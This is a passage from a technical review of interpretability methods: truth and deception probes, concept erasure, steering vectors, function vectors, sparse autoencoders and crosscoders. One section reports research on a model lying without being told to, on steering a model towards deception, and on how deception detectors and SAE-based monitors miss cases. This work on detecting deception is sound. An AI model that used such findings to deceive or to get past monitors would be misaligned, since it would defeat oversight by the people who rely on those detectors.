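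The expectation-inverted set makes the joint probe even harder to interpret. On that set, the probe has to score false statements as honest, while on the five kinds of truth it has to score true ones as honest, so it can't be measuring literal truth alone. It might detect whether a statement is what the user asked for, or it might add up several separate signals.

### Comparing probes with Mahalanobis cosine

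The low cosines between probes in these studies are weaker evidence of context-specific representations than they seem. Activations vary much more along some directions than others. In Ying and colleagues' data, fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions account for most of the variation. Two probes can therefore have a low cosine because they differ in dimensions where activations hardly vary, yet still give nearly the same results.

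The team therefore compares probe directions a and b with

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test domain. This is the Mahalanobis cosine. Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated dimensions with variances of 100 and 1, and the probes are a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3). The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which suggests that the probes are nearly opposite. The Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, because both probes give the same weight to the dimension that varies.

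The Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variance in how well probes transferred between pairs of domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five kinds of data, it always explained at least 95%, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 1%.

The 98% is less surprising given that aᵀΣb is the covariance between the two probes' scores, which makes the Mahalanobis cosine their correlation on the test data. A test domain's own probe is almost perfect, so any probe whose scores closely follow it will also do well. The measure also can't predict transfer to a domain with no labels, because it needs a probe trained on that domain. It still shows that nearly perpendicular weights do not imply unrelated features. That weakens the argument from low cosines in Azizian and colleagues' study and in *Correctness Is a Direction*, but not the evidence from actual failures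 of transfer.

Ying and colleagues also found that training can change the geometry. They compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with chat models made from them by further training, called post-training. They trained probes on the sets for definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth, then tested them on sycophantic lying. For the Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the probes scored 0.74 on the base version and 0.62 on the chat version. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they scored 0.74 and 0.59. Qwen models showed the same shift only when the team regularised the probes more strongly. Ying and colleagues suggest this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they didn't test whether changing the geometry changes the behaviour.

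### Removing truth directions

The team used two methods of concept erasure to look for directions with different degrees of generality. The first is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which finds several directions for one property:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property, and call its unit direction w.
2. Remove that direction from every activation: h′ = h − (h·w)w.
3. Train a new probe on the changed activations. It finds a direction perpendicular to w.
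4. Repeat until the probes do no better than chance, or until there are enough directions.

Ying and colleagues' two-stage version, Stratified INLP, starts with the most widely shared directions:

1. Run INLP on all the domains together, then on smaller groups of domains. The team took five directions from all domains, three from the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional sets, and six from those sets without the logical one.
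2. Remove all these directions, then run INLP separately on each domain. The team took four directions from each.

The first general direction classified every domain with accuracy between 0.85 and 1.00. Most domain-specific directions from the second stage were accurate on their own domain and near chance elsewhere. This is good evidence that domain-specific directions exist, since a probe trained on a single domain would normally mix specific and shared directions.

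Passing the first stage is weaker evidence for shared directions, because a sum of separate directions would also have passed. Finding five general directions in a row doesn't settle whether the directions are shared, because the second stage shows that each domain stores truth along several directions, and a joint probe could add up a different set each time.

The other method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), makes a property impossible to predict linearly in a single step. Belrose and colleagues introduced it in 2023. For true and false statements, it works as follows:

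1. Compute the overall mean μ and covariance Σ of the activations, and the difference d between the mean for true statements and the mean for false ones.
2. Rescale the activation space so that the activations vary equally in every direction.
3. Project out the direction in which the two means differ in the rescaled space.
4. Undo the rescaling.

These steps reduce to one formula:

h′ = h − [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d] d

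The fraction measures how far an activation lies towards the true side, after allowing for correlations with other features, and the formula subtracts that fraction of d. True and false statements then have the same mean, so a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess. Projecting out d would also make the means equal, but LEACE does so with the smallest average change to the activations. INLP often has to remove more, because the direction of a trained probe generally isn't the difference in means.

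Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase one kind of truth at a time, then retrained and retested all the probes. Probes for the erased kind fell to chance accuracy. Probes for the other kinds stayed perfect on their own data, so they had other information to use. But they now transferred to some kinds and failed completely on others, depending on which kind was erased.

This result is harder to explain without shared features. If every kind of truth had its own perpendicular direction, erasing one direction would not affect transfer between two other kinds. A model the team fitted to these results assigned most of the truth information to subspaces shared by three to six domains.

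### Steering along general and specific directions

The team also tested whether the directions from Stratified INLP affect a model's answers. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 1,024 factual questions, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They then steered the model at one layer and measured the change in log P(correct) − log P(wrong).

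Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, multiplying the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.05 and 0.93. Even on the questions where the model was already most confident, the changes were only about +0.10 and −0.11. The domain-specific directions made wrong answers less likely but left the probability of correct answers unchanged, and they had almost no effect when the model initially favoured the wrong answer.

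Ying and colleagues explain the difference by noting that the test contains only factual questions, which suits directions from factual domains, while the general direction also includes variation related to sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one, so a test on sycophantic answers might favour different directions. The experiment shows that a direction that classifies every domain can steer poorly, but one factual test can't show that general directions are always worse.

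### Spontaneous and instructed deception

In many experiments on deception, researchers tell the model to lie, but developers worry more about models that lie without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares the two kinds of deception in Llama 3.1 70B. Some prompts told the model to be honest, to make something up or to leave something out. Others only gave it an incentive to deceive, and a second language model judged whether it had done so.

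In activations from the responses, the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Probes trained on spontaneous deception reached 98% balanced accuracy on instructed deception, and the best probe trained on instructed deception reached 89% on spontaneous deception. But when probes also had to classify the type of deception, those trained on instructed deception correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, though they classified nearly every honest answer correctly. A detector trained on instructed lies could therefore miss many of the spontaneous lies it is needed to detect.

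Luikham also steered the model towards deception with vectors from each setting. The judge scored the answers from 0 to 100.

| Prompts | Type of deception | No steering | Vector from instructed deception | Vector from spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to deceive | Fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
| Incentive to deceive | Omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Told to be honest | Fabrication | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
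| Told to be honest | Omission | 1.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |

Luikham concludes that instructed vectors steer better across settings, the reverse of the pattern for probes. In this table, the instructed vectors' advantage comes almost entirely from fabrication. The spontaneous fabrication vector may have been weaker because the model rarely fabricated anything spontaneously, so there were few examples to build it from.

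The best token position for detecting deception also differed from the best one for steering it. The most effective steering vectors came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe detected spontaneous deception with only 53% balanced accuracy, barely above chance. At this token in layer 35, the directions from the two settings were almost perpendicular.

These results come from one model. The human and the automatic judge agreed on 85% of fabrications and 82% of omissions. The instructed vector turned 97% of spontaneous fabrications into honest answers and the spontaneous vector turned 86%, but random vectors also turned 35%, so some of the effect comes from disturbing the model, whatever the direction.

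Perfect transfer can be misleading too. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) trained probes on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's lies about geography, science or history, with 12 facts in each domain. A probe trained on any one domain separated lies from honest answers perfectly in the other two. However, every lie came from the same role-playing prompt, while the honest answers came from short direct questions. A probe that only detected the role-playing prompt would also have scored perfectly, as Nyoma acknowledges. Testing on a new domain can't expose this confound because all three domains share it.

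Changing the format of the lies is a better test. In another experiment, Nyoma changed both the model family and the way of eliciting lies, and the mean AUROC was 0.82. This suggests that the transfer depends on something more general than one template, although two prompts that ask for lies may still have more in common with each other than with an honest question. Ying and colleagues' expectation-inverted set avoids this problem by using the same prompt for true and false statements.

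### Function vectors

The same question applies to whole tasks. A model can learn to name capitals from examples, such as "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:", or from an instruction to name the capital of Egypt. A function vector is a vector that makes a model perform a task when we add it to the activations, even if the prompt contains no examples. Todd and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. It uses attention heads, the components of a layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and has five steps:

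1. Collect prompts with several examples of the task that the model completes correctly. For each attention head, average its output at the last token.
2. Make uninformative prompts by shuffling the answers, so that Japan might go with Santiago.
3. Run the model on these prompts, replacing one head's output with its average from step 1. Measure how much this raises the probability of the correct answer.
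4. Select the heads with the largest effects and add up their averages from step 1. The sum is the function vector.
5. Add this vector to the activation at an early layer and test whether the model now performs the task.

This method differs from a difference in means because step 3 selects heads by their effect on the answer. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended it to instructions. They replaced the shuffled examples with text that didn't describe the task, and compared the vectors from instructions with those from examples on about 50 simple tasks.

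Instructions also produced working function vectors. In the best models, adding one raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on prompts with no examples or instructions. But the two methods selected mostly different heads. Of the top 20 heads for each, only 7 were the same in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and 4 in the 8-billion-parameter ones. The overlap is small but larger than chance would produce, since the larger models have 1,024 heads and two random selections of 20 would share about 0.4 on average.

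Different heads could write similar vectors, so the team also added both vectors at once. This usually worked better than adding either one alone, as it would if the two vectors contained different information. In some models, though, adding the same vector twice helped about as much. The heads selected with instructions were also more useful for building vectors from examples than the heads selected with examples were for building vectors from instructions. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of prompt use partly overlapping mechanisms, but note that their method can't rule out a common representation.

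Smaller changes to a prompt matter much less. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) used eight templates for each of 12 tasks, ranging from "The capital of X is" to "capital(X) =". It computed a vector for each template as the difference in means between correct and incorrect examples, a simpler definition than Todd and colleagues', then tested that vector on the task's other templates. Across six models, this gave 4,032 pairs of templates. The table shows accuracy on some of the tasks for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

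| Task | Same template | Other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Plurals | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Capitals | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Past tense | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| English to Spanish | 0.83 | 0.66 |

Vectors transferred as well between templates of different styles as between templates of the same style. When a vector transferred poorly, it usually hadn't worked well on its own template either. The cosine similarity between two templates' vectors was almost useless for predicting transfer. The task alone explained 40–59% of the variance in transfer, and adding the cosine explained at most another 1.1 percentage points.

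Every template contained a word that identified the task, such as "capital" or "antonym", so the vector may have strengthened a task the prompt had already named, which is easier than introducing a new one. Consistent with this, steering worked best on tasks the model could already do fairly well without examples.

### Features shared across tasks

Parts of a task can also have a shared representation. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) studies puzzles in which a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model must infer a country the prompt never names. One prompt gives examples of cities followed by capitals, and another gives universities followed by telephone calling codes. The researchers copied the output of one pair of attention heads from a calling-code prompt into a capital prompt. For example, if the calling-code prompt was about a Swiss university,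 they checked whether the model now favoured Bern.

The capital of the copied country usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands among the model's answers, but after the copying it ranked first more than 40% of the time and in the top ten at least 73% of the time. These heads therefore carry the country in a form that works for both tasks, while the rest of the model determines whether the answer is a capital or a calling code. Because the copied output changes the answer in a different task, this is stronger evidence of a shared feature than a probe that works on both tasks.

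Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, looked for a shared axis for a hidden rule. In their game, a model sees one of four made-up words, answers "left" or "right", and is told whether it was correct. Two rules give opposite answers for every word, and the rule in force changes without warning. After a change, a model that learns each word separately must get every word wrong once, but a model that infers the rule can make one mistake and then get the other words right.

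Zeng and Wang sorted sessions by whether the model showed this kind of inference, then used two measures of how it represented the rule. Cross-condition generalisation is the accuracy of a probe trained to distinguish the rules on two of the words and tested on the other two. This is the transfer test from the earlier table, which a sum of separate directions would fail. The parallelism score is the cosine between the shifts that a change of rule produces for different words, so a score of 1 means the shifts all point in the same direction.

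| Measure for the hidden rule | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe accuracy | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| Cross-condition generalisation | 0.754 | 0.850 |
| Parallelism score | 0.407 | 0.495 |

When the models inferred the rule, they represented it more consistently across words, especially in the later layers. But the parallelism score was only about 0.5, so much of the shift depended on the word. The models represented the words themselves in almost the same way in both kinds of session.

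Two training experiments suggest that the shared axis matters for behaviour. Fine-tuning models on sequences from the game raised the share of sessions with inference from 16.2% to 76.1% and made the rule's representation more parallel. Zeng and Wang then trained models only to make these shifts more parallel, not to predict the game's text. This raised the share to 43.2%, and worked much better in the middle and later layers than in the early ones. The result is some of the best evidence that a shared representation helps a model apply what it learned in one case to another. However, the second experiment used labels for the hidden rule, so the training also gave the models information about which trials belonged together.

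## Do sparse autoencoders separate shared features from specific ones?

Probes, contrasts and function vectors start from a property or task that a researcher has already named, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs only a large collection of activations. It learns thousands of directions at once, and the researcher then works out what each latent represents by looking at which inputs activate it. Ideally, some latents would track features the model uses everywhere, and others would track features that matter in only one context or for only one behaviour.

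### The training objective

An encoder turns an activation a into a code f, and a decoder turns the code back into an approximate activation â:

f = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the two b terms are constant vectors. Each entry of f is the value of one latent, and each column of W_dec is that latent's direction, which usually has length 1. In its simplest form, training minimises

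‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Newer designs limit activity in other ways. For example, a TopK SAE keeps only the k largest values and sets the rest to zero.

The penalty can rule out some of the rotations that make Gaussian factors unidentifiable. Suppose praise and medicine have perpendicular directions u and w, and each occurs independently in 10% of answers with a value of 1. Then 18% of answers contain exactly one of them and 1% contain both. With one latent along u and another along w, the average penalty (for λ = 1) is 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.20. Latents along axes rotated by 45 degrees can also reconstruct every answer, but they need two active latents for praise alone or medicine alone. Their average penalty is 0.27, which is higher than the penalty for the true directions.

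This works because the features are rare and usually occur apart. Even then, an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the true directions. Shi and colleagues describe a simulation by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) with 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and SAEs with 3,200 latents. Two common types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the true directions had a latent with cosine similarity above 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions in the same setting. The true directions in a real language model are unknown, so researchers can't check which of these cases applies.

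### When two features occur together

Suppose that praise and exclamation marks always occur together, each with a value of 1, so the activation is u + w. Two separate latents have a total value of 2, while a single latent along (u + w)/√2 reconstructs the same activation with a value of √2, or about 1.41. If the SAE instead limits the number of active latents, the single latent uses one of them rather than two. Sparsity favours the single latent in both cases, and the data contain no example of one feature without the other to show that they are separate.

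Even data with such examples may not solve the problem. In the next table, the two features usually occur together but sometimes occur alone. The numbers are counts of active latents.

| Answer contains | Share of answers | Separate latents | Separate latents plus one for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise and exclamation marks | 8% | 2 | 1 |
| Praise only | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| Exclamation marks only | 2% | 1 | 1 |
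| Average over all answers | | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Adding the third latent makes the code sparser with no loss of accuracy. The praise latent is then active in only a fifth of the flattering answers, so turning it off would leave most of the flattery in place. *Tree SAE* (2026) calls this feature composition, and gives the example of a latent for red triangles instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also notes that sparsity favours composite latents when two factors often occur together.

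### Language-specific and shared latents

Language is one of the clearest tests of separation, because the true label of each text is known and translations keep the meaning nearly constant. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, searched about two million latents in existing SAEs for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. Each of the 16 layers had about 131,000 latents, with at most 32 active at a time. Their method, SAE-LAPE, has four steps:

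1. For each latent, compute the share of tokens that activate it in each of 15 languages.
2. Rescale these shares to add up to 1 and compute their entropy, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, which is low when the activity is concentrated in a few languages.
3. Keep only latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in some language.
4. Assign each latent to every language whose original share is at least half of the highest one. A latent assigned to only one language is language-specific.

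For example, a latent that is active on 60% of French tokens and 20% of Spanish tokens counts as specific to French. If it were active on 40% of Spanish tokens, it would count as shared. A specific latent can therefore be active in several languages, as long as it is much more active in one of them.

The search found 540 language-specific latents, mostly in the middle and late layers. Latents shared by two to eight languages were distributed similarly, while those shared by nine or more were mostly in the early and middle layers. Andrylie and colleagues relate this to an earlier theory that models convert text into language-independent meanings in the early layers and back into a particular language in the late layers.

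The count of 540 depends on the thresholds, which exclude latents for rare words or constructions even if these occur in only one language. Some latents that passed had unexpected triggers. A Turkish-specific latent responded to verb endings in Romance languages, and a Japanese-specific one responded strongly to parts of Bulgarian words.

To test whether the model uses these latents, the team subtracted the latents' directions in all layers. This mainly made the model worse at predicting text in the target language, and the effect was more confined to that language than when they suppressed language-specific neurons. Adding the directions had little effect on text in the target language but could severely disrupt the model's handling of other languages.

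*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler score: a latent's mean value in one language minus its average across nine others. One latent in layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B had a mean of 16.5 in Chinese, 4.7 in Japanese, 2.5 in Korean, 2.0 in Thai, and at most about 0.5 in each of the other six languages. Its score for Chinese was about 15.4.

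The team then took the two highest-scoring latents for a language and projected their directions out of the activations at one layer. The model's prediction loss rose much more in that language than in others, though the size of the effect varied widely by layer. In some layers, removing both French directions increased the loss on French text by more than the sum of their separate effects. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, however, the second latent selected as French-specific was also one of the top two Spanish latents, which helps explain why the loss on Spanish text also rose.

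These latents respond to context as well as vocabulary. When a French or Korean noun followed a Spanish phrase, the Spanish latents became more active on the noun, and the latents for the noun's own language became less active. A latent for Spanish can therefore indicate that the surrounding text is Spanish even when the current word isn't.

### What language steering costs

Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, measured how steering with one language latent affects the quality of a model's work. They asked three models to translate English sentences without naming the target language, and added the latent's direction to steer the output into that language. They compared this with naming the language in the prompt and with steering using language-specific neurons. The table shows averages over German, Spanish, French,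 Japanese and Chinese. Each cell gives the percentage of outputs in the right language, followed by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation.

| Model | Language named in the prompt | SAE latent | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 98%, 30.9 | 96%, 9.1 | 5%, 0.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97%, 34.8 | 91%, 11.7 | 25%, 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95%, 30.7 | 91%, 14.8 | 45%, 11.2 |

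SAE steering usually produced the right language, but its BLEU scores were less than half those from prompting. The translations were largely correct, but the scores fell because the steered models often kept writing after finishing the translation, sometimes repeating the same digit. Zwirner and colleagues chose the latent for each language by its results on this same task, so a latent chosen in advance might do worse.

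Steering was more useful on a harder task, in which the Llama model read an English passage and question and had to answer in another language. Each language had 100 questions. The first percentage in each cell is the share of answers in the right language, and the second is the share that were also correct.

| Answer language | Instruction | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 36%, 27% | 38%, 27% | 84%, 60% |
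| Spanish | 29%, 18% | 80%, 44% | 95%, 64% |
| Chinese | 20%, 13% | 82%, 46% | 96%, 55% |

Among the answers in the right language, steering alone was 4 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the instruction alone. Steering could be reducing accuracy, but the difference could also be chance, because the instruction produced as few as 20 such answers per language.

### Feature splitting

Language is a favourable case because it is prominent and affects nearly every token. Subtler features are more vulnerable to several known failures, including feature splitting, in which an SAE replaces one general latent with several narrower ones. It might have separate latents for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. With more latents, an SAE can place directions closer to particular groups of activations and so reconstruct them at a lower loss.

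In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) reproduced this in a toy model. As Shi and colleagues describe it, the data were two clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so there were only two true features. Yet over a wide range of penalty weights, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents. The number of latents an SAE learns is therefore poor evidence of how many features the model has.

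Makelov and colleagues also found splitting in GPT-2 Small, where at least ten latents represented a feature with only two possible values. Each latent was active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme, and the sets hardly overlapped. Latents like these look specific to a context even though the feature they represent is shared.

### Feature absorption

Feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues identified in 2024, can occur when one feature is a special case of another. For instance, complimenting the user's question is a kind of praise. If an SAE has a separate latent for each, both must be active when the model compliments a question. But if the question-compliment latent also includes the praise direction, the praise latent can stay inactive in those cases. Sparsity training favours this because it gives the same reconstruction with one active latent instead of two.

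The praise latent then doesn't activate on compliments on a question, so a monitor based on it would miss every one. A researcher who inspected the latent's strongest examples would see nothing wrong, because they all still contain praise.

Chanin and colleagues found a real example in Gemma 2 2B, where a latent for the word "short" had absorbed the information that the word begins with S. Another latent was active on words that begin with S and agreed well with a linear probe for that property (an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect), but it was inactive on "short". When the team switched off the latent for "short", the model's score for the letter S fell by more than 6 relative to its average score for the wrong letters, while switching off any other latent changed it by less than 0.5.

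Across many SAEs, average absorption rates reached about 35% and rose with dictionary size and sparsity. Shi and colleagues point out that these tests cover only first-letter spelling and depend on hand-set thresholds.

*HiPACE* (2026) calculates when a related loss of detail becomes the cheaper solution. In its model, a parent feature such as fruit has k active children, such as apple and banana, and each child differs from the parent by a component of size α. Keeping k child latents costs λk. Using only one latent for fruit costs λ plus a reconstruction error of kα². The two costs are equal at

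λ_c = α²k/(k − 1)

With two children and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. If the penalty weight is above this threshold, the single fruit latent gives a lower loss, and the autoencoder loses the difference between apples and bananas. This is the reverse of the spelling example, where the specific latent replaced the general one.

Other recent papers try to prevent these failures. *C²R* (2026) argues that splitting and absorption occur because the usual penalty is applied to each activation separately. It adds a term that rewards consistency across examples, and reports much less splitting and absorption with no loss in reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs instead use nested sets of latents, each of which must reconstruct the activation by itself. In a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs, increasing the number of latents from 4,000 to 65,000 made absorption worse for every design except Matryoshka. But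 as Shi and colleagues note, nesting imposes a hierarchy on the latents in advance and doesn't show that the model uses the same hierarchy.

### Mixtures of correlated features

An SAE with too few latents has a different problem, which Chanin and colleagues named feature hedging in 2025. Suppose only one latent is available for both praise (u) and exclamation marks (w), and exclamation marks accompany 80% of the flattering answers and occur nowhere else. If the latent points along praise alone, the average squared error on flattering answers is 0.8, because it misses every exclamation mark. The direction with the lowest error is about 0.75u + 0.66w, which cuts the error to 0.09, so the SAE learns a mixture of the two even without a sparsity penalty. In the tests by Joshi and colleagues, the GemmaScope SAEs also did worst on the data set with correlated concepts.

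A larger dictionary can reduce hedging but tends to increase absorption. The number of active latents involves a similar trade-off. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reported in 2026 that SAEs mix correlated features when too few latents are active and mix features in other ways when too many are. They concluded that many widely used SAEs have too few active latents.

However, a mixed latent is not always a mistake. Shi and colleagues point out that the language model itself may store two correlated features as one. The SAE would then describe the model correctly, even though a person would list two features.

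### Different seeds and different sizes

Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds and found that the SAEs learned substantially different features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) follows their method for comparing SAEs. It pairs the latents of two SAEs one-to-one so that the paired directions are as similar as possible. A pair counts as shared only if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions both produce it, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in each case.

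Results depend on the SAE and the criterion for matching latents. Leask and colleagues (2025) compared two small SAEs with 3,072 latents each and found that 94% of the latents in the first had a counterpart in the second with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This test compared only decoder directions and let several latents share a counterpart, so it was looser than one-to-one matching on both encoder and decoder directions.

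*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) confirms that many latents don't reappear with a new seed, but finds that the stable ones carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text and had weak effects individually. They were more consistent as a group, because they tended to lie in the same subspaces in every run. For example, if one run learned the directions u and w, another might learn two directions rotated by 45 degrees within the same plane.

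*Aligned Training* (2026) reports a training method that makes SAEs with 65,000 latents agree more closely across seeds. Such claims need careful controls. The earlier archetypal SAE seemed very stable, but Brzozowski and Chung (2026) traced this to starting every run from the same initial directions, and found no advantage when the starting points were independent. Agreement between runs also doesn't prove that the latents are correct, since every run could learn the same mixture of praise and exclamation marks.

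Leask and colleagues also asked whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that cannot be divided further. They took latents from a large SAE that had no close match in a smaller one and added them to the smaller one. This reduced the smaller SAE's squared error by about 10%, so its original set of features was incomplete.

To test whether latents can be divided, the team trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of an SAE for GPT-2. With only 2,304 latents, this "meta-SAE" explained 55% of the variance in the directions, using about four latents for each direction. Many of the original latents therefore appear to be combinations of simpler parts. The team analysed only the directions and didn't test the effect of changing the parts in a running model, so the result doesn't show that the language model uses those parts.

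### Comparison with supervised dictionaries

If the relevant features are known, a researcher can build a dictionary from labels and see how close an SAE comes to it. Makelov and colleagues did this for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had shown roughly how the model chooses the name. Some attention heads detect the repeated name, and later heads avoid it and copy the other one.

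The team described each sentence by three attributes: the recipient's name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. They then computed a vector for every value of each attribute. The vector for "the recipient is Mary" is

u_Mary = (mean activation when the recipient is Mary) − (mean activation over all sentences)

An activation is approximately the overall mean plus one vector for each attribute. To change the recipient from Mary to Mike, the researcher subtracts u_Mary and adds u_Mike. The edit succeeds if the model predicts the same next token as it would with the activation from a real sentence about Mike.

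SAE latents have no labels, so an algorithm chose up to two latents to remove or add so that the edited activation came as close as possible to the one from the real sentence about Mike. The team also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced, because an SAE with a separate latent for every combination of names and order could otherwise pass the test by swapping the whole activation, without separating any features.

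Standard SAEs trained on these sentences preserved the information the task requires, but were much worse than the supervised vectors at changing one attribute. Letting the algorithm change more latents hardly helped. Standard SAEs trained on general web text were even worse at editing, and their reconstructions lost much of the task information.

Two newer designs, especially TopK, were competitive with the supervised vectors. However, the team trained these SAEs on sentences from the task itself and set the TopK SAE to use three active latents, the same as the number of attributes. In ordinary text, the number of features is unknown. The result shows that a sparse code can separate the attributes when its training data and number of active latents match the task, but a general-purpose SAE might not.

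Board games also provide known features to test SAEs against. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a chess-playing model. The best SAEs scored 0.48 on a measure of how well single latents identified properties of the board, while linear probes scored 0.98, so the SAEs captured much less information about the game than the activations contained. They had still found some real information, because SAEs trained on an untrained copy of the model scored only 0.11.

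### Training a model to have nearly orthogonal features

All the repairs so far change only the SAE, not the language model. *Superposition Without Interference?* proposes changing both. Its method first retrains an SAE with a penalty on the squared dot product between each pair of decoder directions, which makes them more nearly perpendicular. It then inserts the SAE after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, freezes its directions, and fine-tunes the rest of the model on mathematics problems, so that the model learns to compute with those features.

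The experiment used 12 latents for male first names and 30 word problems. Whenever the latent for one name became active, the researchers replaced it with the latent for another. Trying every combination gave 3,960 tests. With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in 74.9% of answers, compared with 62.2% without a penalty, and mathematical accuracy was about the same. In one answer, replacing the latent for "Mike" with one related to aquariums led the model to write about Aquaman, and it still solved the problem.

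The benefit was less clear for other changes in the text. The share of the original answer that remained after the edit was 0.763 without a penalty and 0.773 with the strongest one, but weaker penalties reduced it to 0.746 and 0.730. Names are also an easy case, because changing who writes the letters doesn't change how many pages there are. Removing flattery while keeping honest agreement would be a harder test. Because the method retrains the model, it doesn't show which features the original model used.

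### When nobody knows which features to look for

Supervised methods usually do better when researchers already know what they are looking for. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues in which ordinary logistic regression outperformed probes built on SAE latents, on average, even with scarce data or noisy labels. Wu and colleagues also found in 2025 that SAEs were not competitive with simpler methods for steering or detecting concepts.

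Defenders of SAEs can reply that these tests assume the researcher already knows what to look for, which is the hardest part to work out. Makelov and colleagues could build their supervised dictionary only because earlier researchers had worked out how GPT-2 solves the task. They also tried other sets of attributes, none of which worked better, and they acknowledge that finding good ones takes a lot of effort for each new task.

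An SAE can suggest features that nobody would have thought to label. Andrylie and colleagues were looking for latents that distinguish languages, but they also found one for conversational English and another for the structure of formal writing. Two Korean latents responded to text about King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. SAE latents also do better than individual neurons or principal components (the directions of greatest variation) when people try to detect concepts with them or describe what activates them.

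A convincing description does not prove that an SAE has found a real feature. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with either the decoder or the encoder frozen at its random starting values, or with the decoder directions kept close to their starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on a standard test of how well descriptions predict activity, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. But when Makelov and colleagues used SAEs to edit names, a frozen decoder did much worse than a trained one, so training the directions helps with some kinds of control.

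SAEs are therefore most useful for generating hypotheses that labelled data can test. In the flattering model, an SAE might have a latent that activates when the model calls a question insightful. The researcher could then write matched answers about medicine, law and cooking, with and without that compliment, and build a difference-in-means vector from them. Even if the latent failed to activate on some of these compliments, the new vector would be built from examples that include them.

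## How can features added by fine-tuning be told apart from those both models share?

Comparing two models is another way to find features specific to a behaviour. Developers fine-tune a base model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, so that it follows instructions or learns a task. If the flattering model began to flatter users only after fine-tuning, its base model is a good control, because any difference between the two models' activations on the same text must come from fine-tuning.

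Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compare it to software review, where engineers check what changed instead of rereading the whole program. They suggest that model diffing could have flagged the overly sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 before its release.

Training a separate SAE on each model would make the comparison difficult, because SAEs can learn different latents even from the same activations. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one set of latents for both models.

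### One code and two decoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method, and *SharedSAE* (2026) describes it as the standard tool for model diffing. Both models read the same text, and an encoder combines their activations into a single code:

f = ReLU(E_base h_base + E_ft h_ft + c)

Each latent j has one value, fⱼ, but two directions: aⱼ in the base model and bⱼ in the fine-tuned model. Two decoders use them to reconstruct the activations:

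ĥ_base = Σ fⱼaⱼ + c_base

ĥ_ft = Σ fⱼbⱼ + c_ft

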